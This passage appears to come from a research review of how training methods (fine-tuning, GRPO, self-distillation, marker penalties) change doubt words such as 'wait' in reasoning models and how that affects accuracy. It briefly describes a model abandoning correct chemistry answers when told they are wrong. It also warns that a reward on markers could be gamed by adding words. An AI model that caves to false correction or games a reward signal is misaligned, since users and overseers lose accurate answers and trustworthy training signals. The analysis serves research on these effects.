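In the 320,000 pairs of mathematics answers, the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 correct ones. About two-thirds of the first answers were wrong, so it corrected 23.3 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 22.8 percent of the correct ones. These rates are nearly equal, and accuracy rose because there were more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. At the same rates, a model that started above about 51 percent accuracy would become less accurate.

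Something about the second pass made correct answers more likely, since another sample of the same kind would on average spoil as many answers as it corrected. The cue's expression of doubt could explain the gain, but so could its instruction to think step by step, which is known to improve reasoning by itself. The second pass also gave the model room to complete work that it had cut short the first time because of the 750-token limit.

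D'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe no neutral second pass. The three other cues they tried show that the gain doesn't depend on one exact wording, but all of them ask for reconsideration. To test whether doubt has an effect, they would need a second pass with the same token limit and a request such as "Please solve the problem step by step".

The gain was larger for the 20 percent of first answers with the highest token entropy, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that reconsideration is most useful when a model is uncertain. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if uncertain answers were wrong more often and the cue worked equally well on both groups. If a second pass corrected 23 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 23 percent of correct ones in each group, accuracy would rise by 4.6 percentage points where 40 percent of first answers were correct and by 13.8 points where 20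 percent were.

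## How training changes the markers and what that does to performance

When researchers block a word during generation, the model can often produce other words that express the same doubt. Training changes the model itself, so training can make expressions of doubt rarer or more common, whatever their wording. But training also changes the length of the responses, the steps they include and the information stored in the model, and each of these affects accuracy.

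### Three training methods

In fine-tuning on traces, a model learns to reproduce example responses. For a problem x and an example response y, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over every token y_t.

Training on an example makes each of its tokens more probable. If the examples often contain "wait", the model learns to write it in similar places, whether or not the word helped the original solution.

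Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses instead. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, each response in a group gets a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. A positive value makes the token more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, A is about 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. A useless "wait" in a correct response therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step.

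Self-distillation uses two copies of one model. The student sees only the problem and writes a response. The teacher reads the same response along with extra context c, such as a correct solution, and calculates its own probabilities for each next token. Kim and colleagues write the loss as

L = Σ KL(p_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, c, y_<t)), summed over every position t,

where y_<t is the response so far. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.6 and "so" 0.4, while the teacher, which can see that the last step was correct, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 1.08 bits, and training reduces it by making "wait" less likely. The student learns to continue confidently at this point, although it lacks the solution that justified the teacher's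 confidence.

### Training on traces with little doubt

Kim and colleagues first used ordinary fine-tuning to test the effect of confident traces. They built two sets of 800 correct responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one written without help and the other with the full solution in the prompt, which removes most of the markers. They then trained the same model on each set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

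| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Solution-guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on the unguided set, a control made up of 800 of the model's own responses, does little harm. The guided responses are also correct, so the large performance losses after training on them must come from how they reach their answers.

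Guided responses differ from unguided ones in more than their missing markers. They average about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for unguided responses, so training on them teaches the model to stop much sooner. They also leave out the search. For example, one problem is to count the ways to place eight rooks on squares of one colour so that none attacks another. In the unguided response, the model considers several methods before it finds that the squares split into two independent groups, while in the guided response it goes almost directly to the split. A model that imitates the guided response learns to state a key idea without searching for it.

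Kim and colleagues used a different method to remove expressions of doubt in their paper on epistemic verbalization. They told each of five models to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 correct traces and trained the model on them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the table also gives the number solved.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
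| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% (4) | 6.7% (2) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% (5) | 3.3% (1) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% (5) | 10.0% (3) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% (15) | 30.0% (9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% (24) | 43.3% (13) |

All five models got worse, but two lost only two problems each. The 32B model lost the most, eleven problems, though this may partly reflect the sampling settings. Kim and colleagues chose the best of several settings for each model before fine-tuning. At that stage, the 32B model solved 80.0 percent of the problems at a temperature of 0.7 but only 50.0 percent at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most likely token. They don't specify the temperature for the models fine-tuned without expressions of doubt. If it was 0, as in their other fine-tuning experiment, the comparable drop is from 50.0 to 43.3 percent, or two problems.

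The first three models pose a different difficulty because they have no reasoning training. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3's base models rarely express doubt, so removing doubt from their traces should change little. Yet Qwen3-8B-Base went from solving five problems to solving one. Chance or the fine-tuning itself probably explains much of the drop. A control group trained on 800 ordinary traces, as in the self-distillation study, would have separated these causes from the effect of removing doubt.

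### Training on traces full of doubt

For the opposite experiment, Kim and colleagues trained models on LIMO, a public set of 800 mathematics traces from three strong reasoning models. "Wait" appears an average of 77 times in each trace. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B and the 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models scored higher on AIME 2024, by a factor of up to 2.6. Kim and colleagues argue that 800 examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the training must mainly change the model's verbal habits.

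Other models of similar size and initial accuracy became much worse after the same training. Kim and colleagues link the difference to the probability each model gave to "wait" and "alternatively" in the LIMO traces before training. Models improved when these words were already plausible continuations, but not when they were very unlikely. This may explain which models benefit, but a low probability for "wait" may also mean that the whole style of the traces is unfamiliar.

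LIMO's traces contain long solutions, checks and changes of method as well as markers, so we can't tell from the gains which of these helped. Kang and colleagues separated some of them by controlling how much reflection a training trace contains. They took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cut them at each of the first six candidate answers, and had the original model write a final answer from there. Each of the six sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with the least reflection covered 6,754 problems and the one with the most covered 3,405.

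Models trained on the most reflective traces were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective ones, averaged over a Llama and a Qwen model. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and corrections after the first answer for only 0.3. The models trained on the most reflective traces also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces help a model get its first answer right by showing several ways to solve the same problem.

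They also tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. They used five training sets, in which the share of problems with a trace where a wrong answer becomes right ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The share made almost no difference to self-correction. After a wrong answer, the Llama model's next answer was right 5.3 percent of the time when it was trained on only corrective traces and 5.0 percent when it was trained on none.

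Reinforcement learning similarly raised the first-answer accuracy of two models by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. These findings are evidence against the idea that training on traces full of doubt helps mainly by teaching models to recover from mistakes, though they don't cover recovery before the first answer.

Training data also affects which words a model uses to express doubt. On AIME 2024, the smallest R1-distilled Qwen model wrote 75 percent more instances of "wait" and 235 percent more of "perhaps" than the 14B version, presumably because the problems were harder for it. Smaller models trained on LIMO also wrote more markers than larger ones, but the increase was mostly in "wait". LIMO contains few instances of "perhaps", so counting only that word would miss most of the difference between the LIMO models.

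### Self-distillation and the teacher's style

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished examples. Self-distillation instead corrects the model on its own responses, which should make the training more relevant to its mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on competition problems outside the training set, which they treat as different in kind from the training problems (out-of-distribution). The table gives results on AIME 2024 for SDPO with the full solution.

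| Model | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | More markers; accuracy 54.7 → 56.0% | Far fewer markers; accuracy down about 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode on | Fewer markers; accuracy about the same | Fewer still; accuracy down about 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | Many more markers; large gain | Shorter responses; accuracy 25 → 23% |

The drops of 41 and 12 percent are probably relative to the starting accuracy. If so, the distilled model's accuracy fell to about 32 percent. Accuracy still dropped, but by less, when the reasoning trace was left out of the teacher's solution.

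After GRPO training, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode used fewer epistemic markers without losing accuracy, so fewer markers need not mean worse reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model originally expressed more doubt than it needed. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to test, because it lets them decide whether the lost markers were useful after seeing whether accuracy fell.

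They traced the loss of markers to disagreement between student and teacher. The average divergence per token was 0.076, but it was 1.9 times as high for the most common form of "wait" and 6.8 times as high for one form of "hmm". Training therefore affects these words more strongly than most others, though the effect may not be specific to doubt. When the model worked without help, the markers had an average token entropy of 1.34, about 3.5 times the overall average, and seeing a solution probably changes token probabilities most where several continuations are possible. Comparing the markers with other forking tokens, such as "suppose", would show whether the higher divergence is specific to words that express doubt.

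The effect grows if the teacher also changes. In one version, Kim and colleagues moved the teacher 5 percent of the way towards the student at each update. Responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further, because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher. Prompting the teacher to express uncertainty helped only slightly.

An example from AIME 2024 shows how hard it is to attribute a particular error to missing doubt. The problem is to count the ways to fill a 2-by-3 grid with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns to 99. The model trained with GRPO found that the top three digits must add up to 8 and gave the correct answer, 45. The model trained with self-distillation derived the same condition but did not apply it when counting, and gave 1,000. In the printed excerpts, the GRPO model's response contains three "waits", but none leads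 to the condition. The other model's response includes "let me check" near the end but still gives the wrong answer.

### When self-distillation adds markers

Self-distillation can also make markers more common. *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, from autumn 2026, tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on for the teacher and off for the student. Reasoning mode produces many more markers, so the student learned to express more doubt by imitating the teacher. In Qwen3-4B, the ten markers became 70.9 percent more frequent per response, while average accuracy on four competitions fell from 46.8 to 42.4 percent.

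Kim and colleagues tried the same arrangement with Qwen3-1.7B. Responses became longer and accuracy rose at first, then declined. When both copies used reasoning mode, markers and accuracy both fell throughout. So training can lower accuracy whether it increases or reduces the number of markers, and which it does depends largely on the teacher.

The main proposal in *Teach Yourself Where to Look* is to train the student on the teacher's attention as well as its token probabilities. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation for the next one. The teacher can attend to the solution, which the student can't see, so the method drops those weights and rescales the rest:

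new weight of token i = teacher's weight of i / total weight on tokens the student can see.

If the teacher puts 0.5 on the solution, 0.3 on an earlier equation and 0.2 on the problem statement, the student's targets are 0.6 for the equation and 0.4 for the problem statement. With this addition, Qwen3-4B reached 50.8 percent accuracy, and its markers increased by only 4.4 percent.

| Qwen3-4B after training | Token probabilities only | With attention |
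|---|---|---|
| Markers per 1,000 tokens, correct responses | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Markers per 1,000 tokens, incorrect responses | 20.3 | 13.7 |
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 7.42 | 3.58 |
| "Check" per 1,000 tokens | 0.46 | 1.21 |
| At least one of 12 attempts correct | 56.5% | 63.8% |

Incorrect responses have more markers under both methods, but differences in problem difficulty could again explain this. The bottom row is more directly relevant to search. The model trained only on token probabilities used "alternatively" more often but solved fewer problems in twelve attempts, so its extra markers did not reflect a wider range of successful approaches.

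The total number of markers also doesn't show which kinds became more or less common. With attention training, the model wrote "wait" about half as often and "check" more than twice as often, so the total could fall even as the model checks more.

Part of the accuracy gap between the methods comes from the limit on response length. The researchers stopped test responses at 16,384 tokens, which hurts a model that writes more. When they raised the limit to about 38,000 tokens, the gap shrank from 8.4 to 5.8 points, so most of it was not due to the original limit.

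### Penalising or rewording the markers

The most direct test changes how training treats the markers and leaves the rest of the method alone. Kim and colleagues did this by altering the advantage in GRPO. For a token y_t from their ten-word list, the new advantage is

Ã_t = min(A_t, −κ), with κ = 0.5,

and for every other token it stays at A_t. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, a "wait" in a correct response would have an advantage of −0.5 instead of 1.73. In a wrong response it would keep its −0.58.

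The trained model wrote shorter responses and was less accurate than with ordinary GRPO, though the drop was smaller than with self-distillation. This is better evidence than the comparison of guided and unguided traces, because the model still learned from its own attempts, without a solution from which it could learn to skip steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller because the model could still express doubt in words that were not on the list.

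The penalty discourages ordinary uses of "likely" and "check" as well as expressions of doubt. As with blocking, a control that penalizes equally common words would show how much harm comes from that. If all eight responses to an easy problem are correct, every advantage is zero, and under GRPO alone the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, each marker in those responses still gets −0.5, so the model keeps learning to avoid the words.

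The shorter responses are harder to interpret, because the penalty may harm performance partly by shortening them. A second run with a penalty on length alone, set to produce equally short responses, would be more informative. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that length isn't the only factor. When they limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, self-distillation scored well early on because more of its responses fit within the limit, but GRPO still did better on the competition tests.

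*Aha-Flow Distillation* takes the opposite approach, changing the words while keeping the reasoning. The researchers had a language model rewrite training traces, with instructions to keep every dead end, correction and check. For example, "Wait, actually the formula is" became "I'm correcting myself: the formula is". The teacher in self-distillation then used the rewritten traces as extra context.

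When the researchers replaced half of the original traces with rewritten ones and changed nothing else, Qwen3-8B's average score on two competitions rose from 59.2 to 59.5 percent. That is about two more correct answers out of 720, since the model answered each competition's 30 problems 12 times. The full method, which pairs rewritten traces with a request for confident reasoning and uses short solutions for the other problems, scored 61.3 percent. Self-distillation with only the short solutions scored 60.8 percent, about three fewer correct answers. Qwen3-4B scored 58.6 percent with the full method and 57.5 percent with only the short solutions.

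These differences are too small to show that the new wording helps, but they don't suggest that removing "wait" does harm. That fits Kim and colleagues' view that expressing doubt matters but the particular word doesn't, since "I'm correcting myself" still marks a correction. The test is weak, though, because only the teacher read the rewritten traces and the student never had to reproduce them.

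### Task coverage and the results in chemistry

In chemistry, self-distillation shortened responses, reduced markers and gave higher accuracy than GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to task coverage, the range of problems a model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. Self-distillation also did well on a set of 131 programming problems, all used for both training and testing.

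To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, the models trained with GRPO scored higher and wrote more markers as the number of training problems grew. Self-distillation lowered these scores most, and removed the most markers, when it had the fewest training problems.

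Kim and colleagues conclude that doubt is mostly redundant on familiar tasks and becomes useful as tasks grow more varied. But a smaller training set also repeats each problem more often. A model that sees the same eight problems in every round can memorise their solutions, which would raise its training score and shorten its responses without helping it much on new problems. Comparing 512 problems of one type with 512 of many types would separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

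Difficulty may also matter. After self-distillation on the full mathematics set, the same model improved from 67 to 73 percent on AMC 2023 with responses about half as long, but its score on the harder AIME 2024 fell from 25 to 23 percent.

Aneesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions, first on 40,000 traces from Kimi K3 and then in two stages on its own responses. The table shows its accuracy alongside the share of traces that contain a backtracking phrase.

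| Stage | Accuracy | Traces with a backtracking phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 100% |
| After Kimi K3's traces | 31.0% | 13% |
| After both further stages | 42.8% | 15% |

The untrained model expressed doubt in every trace and almost never found the product. Worked examples in the prompt fixed most of its formatting errors but left accuracy at 1 to 2 percent, so it mainly lacked chemical knowledge, which expressing doubt can't supply. In the two later stages, accuracy rose by 11.8 points with almost no change in backtracking phrases. These results are consistent with task coverage, since all the questions are of one kind, but the simpler explanation that the model learned chemistry fits them equally well.

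The later stages mostly improved reliability. In a repeated-sampling test, single-attempt accuracy rose by about 13 points between the first and last trained versions. The share of reactions that the model solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4 points, and the phrase count did not reflect either change.

Aneesh and colleagues also tested how the trained model responds when told that its answer is wrong, whether or not it is. The model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers, compared with 3 to 6 percent after a neutral request to review them. It corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong answers. The model could still reconsider, but it didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They suspect that it never learned when to revise because its training traces rarely show a revision. They didn't train a version on traces with more revisions, so this remains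 a hypothesis.

### What happens when the count becomes a target

A measure often becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a model expresses doubt 20 times per response and uses a listed word in 16 of those cases. After a penalty on listed words, the count falls to 4. The model may now express doubt only 5 times, still using a listed word 80% of the time. Or it may still express doubt 20 times but use unlisted phrases such as "hold on" or "I'm not sure" in the other 16 cases. Kim and colleagues' marker penalty could have caused either change or a mixture of both, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

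Rewriting traces creates the same problem even without a penalty. A model that learned to write "I'm correcting myself" would have a lower marker count even if it corrected itself just as often. *Aha-Flow Distillation* gives no marker counts for the trained models, so it is unclear whether their wording changed.

Rewarding markers would probably distort the count more, because adding a word is easier than finding an error. Salimi and colleagues left hedges and backtracks out of their reward for this reason. GRPO could magnify even a tiny bonus. If it samples two responses to a problem, both correct, and one earns 1.01 instead of 1.00 for its extra markers, dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into advantages of +1 and −1. On problems the model always solves, it would learn only from the bonus.

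Prompting gives some idea of what a reward might produce. When Aneesh and colleagues asked their model to consider alternatives before answering, backtracking phrases rose from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of training, but accuracy did not improve at any stage. Asking the model to think more lengthened its traces from 488 to 651 tokens on average, also without improving accuracy.
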